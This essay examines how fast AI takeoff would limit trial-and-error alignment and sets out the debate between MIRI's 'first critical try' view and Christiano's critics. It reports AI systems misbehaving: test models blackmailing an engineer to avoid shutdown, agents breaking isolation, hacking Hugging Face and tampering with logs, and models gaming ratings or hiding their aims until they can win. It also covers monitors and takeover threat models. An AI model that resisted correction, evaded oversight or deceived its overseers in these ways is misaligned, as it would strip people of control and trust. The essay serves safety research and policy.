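# Rapid AI takeoff, trial and error in alignment, and decisions on unclear evidence

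## What trial and error on alignment involves, and how faster progress shortens it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Developers do most of this work by trial and error. They train a model, look for unwanted behaviour, change the training and look again. Engineers have made most technologies safe this way. The method works only if there is time for another attempt and the last failure left someone still able to try again.

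A long-running argument in AI safety holds that if AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, developers could lose the chance to learn by trial and error. They would have time for too few attempts, and one uncorrected failure could be irreversible, for instance if nobody could switch off a system that was pursuing aims nobody gave it. They would also have to decide whether to train, release or halt the next model with little evidence, much of it open to several interpretations.

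Trial and error is the default because nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour directly. Developers write a procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers. In pre-training, the adjustments make the model better at predicting text across a huge collection of documents. In post-training, they make its answers and actions score better with human raters or automatic graders, largely through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, told Yascha Mounk that programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to some piece of code and repair it, but that there is no such line to find when a chatbot threatens a reporter.

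Soares is right that developers cannot find a fault by reading the model's numbers, but he is a little too pessimistic about the training, because they can sometimes find out by experiment which part of it caused the fault. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), describes the general method as a loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and iterating. For an AI model, one full turn of the loop is a correction cycle, in which somebody notices a fault, finds its cause, changes the training, retrains the model and confirms that the change worked.

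### One correction cycle

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually full record of how a company traced a trivial fault. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, staff began counting its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the GPT-5.1 launch. The increase did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue it until GPT-5.4, some months later, when the creatures became much more common.

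A fault like this shows up only in a large volume of ordinary use, so it goes unnoticed until enough people run into it. Anthropic found a much more serious fault through deliberate testing. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models, like models from other developers, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Testing is faster than waiting for complaints, but it finds only the faults that someone thought to test for.

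Diagnosing a problem means testing competing explanations for it. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Staff then compared training outputs with and without words for such creatures, and found that the reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That reward didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy setting. During training, the rates with and without the setting rose nearly in proportion to each other, which suggested that the style had spread from that setting to the rest, probably helped by model-written answers that were reused as training examples.

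Anthropic considered two explanations for the blackmail. Either its post-training was accidentally rewarding such behaviour, or the tendency came from pre-training and post-training had failed to remove it. To test these, the company ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggested that post-training was failing to remove the tendency. Nearly all the alignment data had come from chat conversations in which the model had no tools. That data had been enough for chatbots but not for agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. Even a small experiment like this requires a training run, so diagnosis takes time even when the first guess is right.

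The next step is to change the training, and the obvious change may do little. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which a model declined to misbehave in situations very like the test, and the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests dropped only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses rewritten to include reasoning about values and ethics lowered the rate to 3%. A different dataset, in which a user faces a moral dilemma and the model gives advice, did equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though it looked far less like the test. Each of these comparisons required another model and another round of measurement.

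Retraining is hard to speed up because a large model's training run can last weeks or months, and the next run may already be under way when a problem is found. In the goblin case, OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Staff added an instruction to the text that steers the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Such an instruction can curb the behavior, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

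Confirming that a fix worked requires tests that differ from the training scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on blackmail after training on artificial scenarios resembling the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail score would have concluded that the fault was fixed. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on that test, and Anthropic also checked, on a smaller model, that better-aligned versions stayed better aligned through further reinforcement learning. The company still does not claim that its auditing can rule out cases in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

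The two cases give a rough idea of how long a cycle lasts. OpenAI first saw the goblins clearly in November 2025 and was still using an instruction to restrain them more than five months later, at the end of April 2026, though the problem was minor and gave it little reason to hurry. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 about four months later in late September, and Opus 4.5 in November. Release dates are only a rough measure of cycle length, and both companies could presumably move faster in an emergency. More staff and more computers help with diagnosis and with trying out changes. They help less with the main training run, and hardly at all with faults that appear only after months of real use.

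### Takeoff, its speed and its continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days to months, a gradual one years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, uses different ranges. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, summarizes them as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. The length matters to alignment because a slow takeoff would give humanity time to coordinate and solve the problem, an argument the essay *Redefining Fast Takeoff* attributes to Bostrom.

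In 2018, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the human-feedback training behind modern chatbots, proposed a different measure. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He added a matching condition, that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Even a four-year doubling would be an unprecedented upheaval, since output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth.

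*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace human labour entirely, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 of the human level. The total grew from about 1.01 units to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a doubling. Christiano's condition therefore holds, even though AI output rises from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years.

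Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known proponent of fast takeoff, rejected world output as a measure of takeoff speed in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects output to stay on trend until the catastrophe, because regulation and slow adoption keep new abilities from showing up in the economy. He has a point when it comes to counting corrections, because their number depends on the calendar time between one level of ability and the next, which output measures at best indirectly.

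Continuity is separate from speed. Progress is continuous if ability passes through the intermediate levels, and discontinuous if it skips some of them. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to calling continuous progress slow, since a continuous takeoff could take less calendar time than a discontinuous one, and its author weakly expects that it would. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains why continuity itself helps safety work. Developers will probably use each generation of models to help align the next, which is likelier to work when the step between them is small. A jump in ability could also defeat all existing safeguards at once.

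Yudkowsky answers that almost everything is continuous if one looks closely enough. The first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but an hour doesn't help if correcting a mistake takes months. Speed determines how many corrections there is time for, and continuity affects how much of a correction made on one system carries over to the next.

### Why takeoff might be fast

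The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI systems may take over AI research. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced that phrase in 1965, reasoning that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual activities could design machines better than itself. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, OpenAI warned that a burst of gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

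AI already speeds up AI research to some extent, though full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, which researchers were using mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that the company's redactions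 make METR's work harder for others to check. The estimate is the best outside measurement of its kind, but it is weak evidence about the industry because it covers one developer and one composite of test scores.

Christiano has become much more alarmed since 2018. In lectures from November 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that much faster gains are likely within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. He also told his audience that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown coming in the next four years, as BetaKit reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

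### How many corrections fit

Invented numbers can illustrate how the speed of progress affects correction. Suppose that, at the old pace, it takes 24 months to get from the last model whose failures people can catch and whose harm they can repair to the first model whose failures they cannot. Suppose also that each correction cycle takes four months, however fast capabilities improve.

| Pace of progress | Calendar time across the gap | Complete four-month cycles |
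|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 months | 6 |
| Twice the old pace | 12 months | 3 |
| Ten times the old pace | 2.4 months | 0 |

The number of corrections is the gap divided by the product of the pace and the cycle length, rounded down. No cycle finishes if the pace is more than six times the old one. If METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace held across the whole gap, it would leave 12.6 months, enough for three corrections. The low end of METR's confidence interval would allow four corrections, and the high end two.

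The result in this example depends mostly on the fixed cycle length. If AI labour shortened the cycle as fast as it raised the pace, the number of cycles would stay at six. The example also runs the cycles one after another, whereas a developer can work on several faults at once. But parallel work does not help when one correction depends on the result of the last, and a developer learns whether a fix generalises only by testing a model that has had it. The 24 months are the least certain figure, because nobody knows where the line between recoverable and irrecoverable failure lies, and a developer could cross it without noticing.

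Rapid progress can also lead developers to train new models before they understand what went wrong in earlier ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. When new models arrive faster than diagnoses, this becomes normal, and developers apply each fix to a more capable system than the one in which they found the fault.

Wentworth's post lists fast takeoff as one way the design loop can fail, since the first system to go through a sudden jump would have to be right on the first try. In a correction that Wentworth accepted, a commenter described the underlying problem more generally as irreversible catastrophe. The commenter argued that trial and error may well find a solution eventually if one exists, but isn't guaranteed to find it within N attempts when circumstances have fixed N in advance. In the most extreme takeoff, N is zero. In a slower one, where developers compete and do not coordinate, N is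 larger, but there is still a deadline that they may miss.

The commenter's version is better because it makes the dispute over takeoff a matter of degree. It also shows that a gradual takeoff is not necessarily safe. Six attempts would be enough if alignment needs four but not if it needs forty, and nobody knows how many it needs. The blackmail case is a minor reason for caution, because an early correction passed the test but the broader improvement came only with later models.

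The same commenter also argued that the problem itself changes as systems grow more capable, so developers never spend the whole of a takeoff iterating on one task. A developer who has completed six corrections may have solved six different problems once each. Anthropic diagnosed a real instance of such a change: its chat-based training had worked, but was no longer sufficient once models began to act as agents. Later research on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which followed the progress on blackmail, describes further kinds of failure in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy. These failures are weaker evidence of change, because the researchers were searching more broadly than before and some of the behaviours may have been present in older models that nobody had examined for them.

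All this assumes that developers can recognise a failed correction. In an interview excerpted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong. If a correction only appears to work, developers have used up an attempt and have no reason to make another. The case for relying on trial and error during a takeoff therefore depends on how many corrections will fit before a failure becomes irreversible, and on whether anyone will be able to tell if they worked.

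## The view that only the first attempt at dangerous capability counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the number of corrections matters much less than the kind of system on which developers make them. They think a developer could complete six correction cycles, or sixty, on systems too weak to do irreversible harm, and still fail at the critical try, which is the first time anyone runs a system that could cause irreversible disaster if it were misaligned. Yudkowsky made this case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). MIRI's *The Problem* states the same position more briefly and claims that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

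Yudkowsky says he would accept a very powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for perfect alignment. He also thinks the problem is soluble. If a textbook from a hundred years in the future arrived today, he believes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months. He thinks they could also work it out without the textbook, given a century and unlimited retries. He is pessimistic because he thinks people have neither the time nor the retries, and that lacking either one would be a grave threat on its own. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon.

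### The argument and its premises

Suppose that a system "wins" if it takes control away from people in a way they cannot reverse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A misaligned system that can win will prevent its own correction.
2. Developers run every earlier test on systems that cannot win.
3. Systems that can win differ from systems that cannot, in ways that affect whether alignment holds.
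4. So the first system that can win must already be aligned when developers run it.

MIRI supports the first premise by arguing that a useful AI system has to keep pursuing its objective when something gets in the way, because otherwise it could not finish long tasks in an unpredictable world. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, changing its plans when its opponent interferes but always playing to win. For a far more capable system with the wrong goal, a developer who tried to change the goal or switch the system off would be another obstacle, because either step would make the system less likely to achieve its existing goal. This does not require emotions or a survival instinct. People can overrule a weak system that behaves this way, but not one that could defeat them.

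In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky uses a spacecraft to illustrate how engineers can lose the ability to correct a mistake. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair some faults after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive an update to undo the mistake. The comparison understates his worry, since the lander was not working against the engineers.

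This premise is plausible for systems that pursue lasting goals, which AI companies are trying to build, but it does not cover every kind of misalignment. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a system might cheat on its tasks or behave erratically without seeking power, and such a failure would not necessarily end humanity. Much therefore depends on how likely misalignment is to produce a schemer, a system that hides its aims until it can act on them.

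The second premise is close to true by definition, because testing a misaligned system that could win would itself be the disaster. Developers can stage a false opportunity and watch what a system does, but MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A capable system could behave well until it had a real opportunity, a strategy MIRI considers obvious enough that even people of modest intelligence manage it.

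One commenter on *The Problem* imagined a satellite with separate software for testing and for launch, whose builders can run only the test software before it leaves the ground. They could fix every fault they found and still not know what would happen in orbit. Tests realistic enough to fool the system would solve this, but the commenter doubted that anyone could build them for a superintelligence. Another commenter answered that developers could build them for weaker systems and improve their methods there. That is a sensible plan, but in proposing it the second commenter concedes the second premise and relies on the lessons carrying over to a superintelligence.

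Developers could also decline to run any AI capable of defeating humanity. Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* that a cautious developer cannot stop the others. He guesses that about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that agreements among the largest companies would only delay this unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. MIRI therefore wants governments to prepare the means to shut down advanced AI projects, and to halt work on superintelligence worldwide until it can be done safely.

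### Whether the difference between weak and strong systems matters

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Yudkowsky gives several reasons for it, the simplest being that a weak system never faces some of the choices a powerful one will. A system first faces a real choice about whether to escape and defeat its makers when it expects to succeed. Developers can train a weaker system on an imitation of that choice, but he expects this to produce only local patches that fail in a far more capable system.

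Other problems may also appear late. Yudkowsky's example is a system that deliberately changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If nothing else is known about the order in which problems arise, he suggests assuming that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after this deception begins. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would need to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the real problems.

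Yudkowsky also expects many problems to appear at once. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, and for most of human history their desires served that end reasonably well. Then people quickly developed many new technologies, including contraception, and their desires no longer served it as well. He takes this as evidence that a system can seem well matched to what it was trained for until its general ability rises sharply, when many of the assumptions behind the match fail together.

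Paul Christiano replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. If people were bred for friendliness, he argues, they would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability. If the friendliest and cleverest of them kept running the programme carefully, the breeding might not fail until far beyond that range. This gives some reason for hope, but it is also only an analogy, and he calls its conclusion tentative.

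Christiano also denies that developers need to make one drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones. He thinks they can keep training as capability rises, so that each stage is close to the last. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in capability, and Christiano thinks he is much too confident about that. The disagreement matters because small steps would weaken the third premise without making it false.

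Christiano thinks developers can study deception in advance, as they can other alignment failures. If they fail to solve it, they lose regardless of what the other problems are. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them. Deception may therefore hide other problems without adding much to the overall risk beyond its own. This answers the claim that deception makes everything else unobservable, but it is less effective against Yudkowsky's claim that some problems do not exist until a system can win. His estimate that half of the problems come late is a guess from ignorance and deserves little weight in either direction.

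Spaceflight is a fairer test of how much a change in conditions matters, because its engineers can rely on a mature science. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky points out that tests on Earth would not have reproduced those conditions exactly, and that knowing the physics and chemistry was not enough. But many spacecraft work on the first try after tests that were also imperfect, so the example shows that a difference between test and use can be fatal, but not how often it will be.

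### How much developers can learn beforehand

The argument so far establishes a requirement but does not show that developers will fail to meet it. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that whatever developers learn from systems that cannot win will not be enough.

In 2022, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that earlier experiments and failures can teach nothing about alignment. He wrote that researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study, unmet standards for understanding what goes on inside AI systems, and theoretical questions still to answer.

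The charge is somewhat unfair to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and that the trouble comes when they can no longer learn from a catastrophic error. His later defenders have a point that the real question is whether people will learn enough. That is a question of degree, which the numbered argument cannot settle.

Christiano was still worried about what would happen in practice. Engineers usually learn which method is right by watching the wrong ones fail, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failure may not force them to solve it until it is too late. He concluded that the critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder and has a smaller effect on the scientific one. He also thought that no current plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot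 of iteration. He therefore accepts that there will be a first critical try, but his reply undermines Yudkowsky's grounds for near certainty that it will go wrong.

Commenters on *The Problem* made the same point by asking what will exist just before superintelligence. MIRI emphasises how briefly AI stayed at the level of top professionals in games such as Go, and originally said that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. A defender of the essay conceded that the original claim was hyperbole. He estimated that Go programs took about eight years to get from playing passably to far surpassing every human, and that chess programs took about forty.

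If AI systems roughly as good as people at research and engineering exist for even a few years before superintelligence, developers could study them, use them for alignment research and have them guard against more dangerous systems. One critic thought that three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, though he still put the overall chance at around 35%. These figures are personal guesses, but the gap between 35% and MIRI's 90% gives an idea of how much the disputed premise affects estimates of the risk.

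Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty remains even if progress is gradual, and compared advanced AI to a dragon raised in a city. Its owner may gain years of experience with it while it is small. Once it is large enough to burn the city, that experience has to carry over correctly the first time, whether the dragon took a day or a decade to grow. Raising a hundred dragons with different owners does not help, because a group that can destroy the city is still different from one that cannot.

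The critic who gave the 35% estimate replied that the comparison treats two levels of ability as one. Systems trained by current methods would start working against people at one level and could win at the other. If they can win long before they would turn against anyone, developers will have highly capable help that is not hostile. If they turn against people long before they can win, developers can catch them, try remedies and see which ones work. The danger is greatest if the two levels are close together. He saw no strong reason to expect that, since individual humans are clever enough to plot against others but not clever enough to overpower humanity.

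Yudkowsky answered with invented numbers. In his example, two dozen things change between the AI systems whose failures people survive and those whose failures they do not. Developers notice early signs of twelve changes, and they predict six more and reproduce those on purpose. If the six changes nobody foresaw make a third of the developers' solutions fail, everyone dies.

One problem with this argument is that if progress is gradual, as Yudkowsky had allowed for the sake of argument, it is unclear why so many things should change at once. He replied that the systems would become smarter than any individual and then smarter than humanity, that each generation would write the next, and that they would gain access to things they never had in training. The list is reasonable, but his critics could expect these changes to come one at a time.

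The other problem is that a two-thirds chance of each safeguard surviving might be enough. A commenter argued that good safeguards overlap, so a single monitor that catches a dangerous plan is enough to stop it. Suppose a developer has three independent safeguards, each with a two-in-three chance of surviving the change. All three survive about 30% of the time, which fits Yudkowsky's pessimism if the design needs every safeguard to work. But at least one survives about 96% of the time, which fits the commenter's optimism if any one is enough. Independence is a generous assumption, however, because a capable system that finds a way around one safeguard may have found a way around the others.

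If takeoff is fast, the two levels of ability could be far apart in capability but reached only weeks apart, leaving no time to learn from the systems in between. Christiano's November 2026 lectures, in which he expects much faster progress soon, therefore make his 2022 reply harder to rely on. Experiments on whether fixes carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones help show how much the early lessons are worth.

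I think the critics have weakened the case for almost certain disaster, but there is still a case for treating the first dangerous system as unlike all the earlier ones. To say which consideration should carry more weight, we would need evidence about how lessons from earlier systems transfer to the first dangerous one.

### Faults that nobody can see

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if developers can see AI's problems and iterate on them, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails. His argument does not depend on a fast takeoff or a system that resists correction. For example, iteration fails when a system has a fault that the people checking it cannot see, however many correction cycles they have.

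Wentworth argues that training on human ratings, a common method, can make this worse because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. He sees the same weakness when a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. Some will fix the errors, but others will make the software fail silently, and over time the dashboard will look better while the product gets worse. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learnt to hold itself in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. In a milder example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero for blackmail but misbehaved in less familiar situations, which suggests that the correction improved the measurement more than the system.

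Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly. Laboratory tests could not reveal the harm lead was doing to people. That would have taken a large-scale test lasting decades, which is in effect what happened. He suggests that AI could do comparable damage to human judgement, slowly enough that people would not recognise the cause in time.

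One objection to Wentworth's general argument is that organisations constantly hide problems from themselves, yet humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that humans would have found it hard to wipe themselves out with the abilities they had in the twentieth century, so they could survive discovering many faults through disasters. With more powerful technology, that might no longer be true.

A commenter made a better objection, which is that Wentworth treats iteration as something that either works or fails. Training on human ratings fixes some faults and hides others, and nobody knows how much good it must do to be enough. The commenter suspected that it would do enough if developers did not overuse it. Wentworth replied that he thinks such intermediate cases are rare. He is almost certain that iteration will fail to align very advanced AI, and if he is wrong, he expects companies' ordinary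 product fixes to be enough without extra research on the method.

Wentworth's analogies do not justify that much confidence. They show ways iteration can fail but are little evidence of how often it will. The commenter also noticed that Wentworth relies on Christiano's argument about goals that are hard to measure, although Christiano considers the effect far less decisive. Trial and error can improve one's skill at persuading a man to vote for a candidate. Helping him decide whether he ought to vote for her is much harder to improve that way, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good.

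The petrol example itself supports the view that the length of testing matters. A fault can escape weeks of tests and still show up after years of use, so people would find some faults in a slower takeoff that they would miss in a fast one. The benefit depends on people noticing the harm and tracing its cause while they can still act, and with lead it took them a very long time to do so.

More time is a less reliable safeguard in another of Wentworth's examples. Someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator to power a house, builds it, finds that it works perfectly and shares the plans. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. They could run the generator for another ten years without finding out, unless someone thought to ask or built the bomb.

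## The view that trial and error can work if development slows down

MIRI concludes that governments should halt work on superintelligence. Other people agree with MIRI about much of the danger but think developers could learn enough from weaker systems to get the first dangerous one right. They worry that nobody can learn that much at the current pace of development.

An incident in July 2026 did a lot to persuade them. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

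The failure hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so people can study it and try to correct it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that later failures will do far more harm. He thinks a group of agents with similar flaws but greater ability could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

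### Why Christiano would slow down early

Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself, and said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with one person no more able to stop them than to stop the US military. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, but still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

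He does not claim to have calculated this. He told his audience that any number is somebody's opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar events to consult. His numbers are consistent with each other, though. In the podcast interview that Mowshowitz excerpted, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. Multiplying that by the 50% chance gives about 17%, and he said separately that the one-year risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed.

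Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, dismissed the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10% risk estimate as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Huang is right that nobody can derive such a figure, as Christiano admits, but that does not make the risk small. The case for slowing down depends more on how fast AI is improving and how it already misbehaves than on any such estimate.

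Christiano expects AI research to speed up dramatically in 2027 and 2028, mostly because of what happened in mathematics. He argues that AI produced more advances there in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and he asks what would follow if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit reported that he told his audience machine learning is a lot like mathematics. It is messier and its experiments need more computing power, but it also gets far more attention and investment. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled strengthened his view. The analogy is suggestive but imperfect, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while an idea for training a better model may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one.

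Faster progress worries Paul Christiano because corrections already work only partly. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In October he said that training on human feedback "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He said his Alignment Research Center's chance of finding a replacement was closer to 10% than 50%.

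Christiano thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, though the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely. Mowshowitz shares much of his alarm but says a more capable group of agents might take its reward and stop, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it.

Christiano doubts that a developer could race ahead and then stop once a model looked dangerous, because companies do not yet have good enough security to stop safely. If a company held back a very powerful model, he thinks there is a good chance that somebody would steal it or that the methods for building it would leak. The company would then be racing against whoever had the stolen copy, and would find it hard to keep waiting. He would therefore probably slow down now and use the time to build the security, governance and risk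 management that a later stop would require. This is a good reason to slow down even if alignment research makes little progress in the meantime.

### Research that speeds itself up

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind*, a post of 6 September 2026. He wrote that AI is "grown more than designed", so people cannot assume it follows human principles or applies them to new cases as a person would. He expects the systems of the next few years to bring further jumps in ability at least as large as recent ones, and to drive more of their own development, according to The Tribune's *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise*.

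Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared minimum safety standards. Laws or international agreements would impose those standards, and auditors or government agencies could check that a company met them before it scaled further, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*. He said OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary, but that this would not be enough.

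Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI agreed with the warning but told OpenAI to give concrete reasons, or people would take the warning for self-interested hype. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI is also trying to build an automated AI researcher within two years.

The paper by Chan and colleagues came out three weeks later, and its 22 authors include Pachocki, Hinton, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion in the usual way, as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

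According to some tentative extrapolations, AI will be automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Whether this would set off an intelligence explosion depends largely on *r*, which compares the growth of the AI workforce with the increasing difficulty of finding new improvements. If *r* is above 1, doubling the total research done more than doubles the AI workforce available for the next round, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows. Estimates of *r* from past data in three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

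The paper acknowledges that the estimates of *r* come from limited data and simplified models, and that several obstacles could prevent or slow an explosion. Nobody knows whether the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. If it does, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Training runs can take three months or more, and the paper presents no direct evidence of how much this would slow progress. It suggests that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would start an explosion, but are probably approaching it.

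Given this uncertainty, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends as a first priority that governments find out how far companies have automated AI research. It suggests placing auditors inside the companies and requiring reports on the pace of progress and the use of AI in important research decisions. It also recommends that governments develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, including a limit on how fast capabilities advance, the power to shut down dangerous experiments and international agreements that countries can verify. The remaining priority is to prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans for major cyberattacks, disruption to jobs and loss of control over AI. Governments would have to prepare in advance because an explosion would move faster than ordinary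 policymaking.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying alignment on them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two of progress on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

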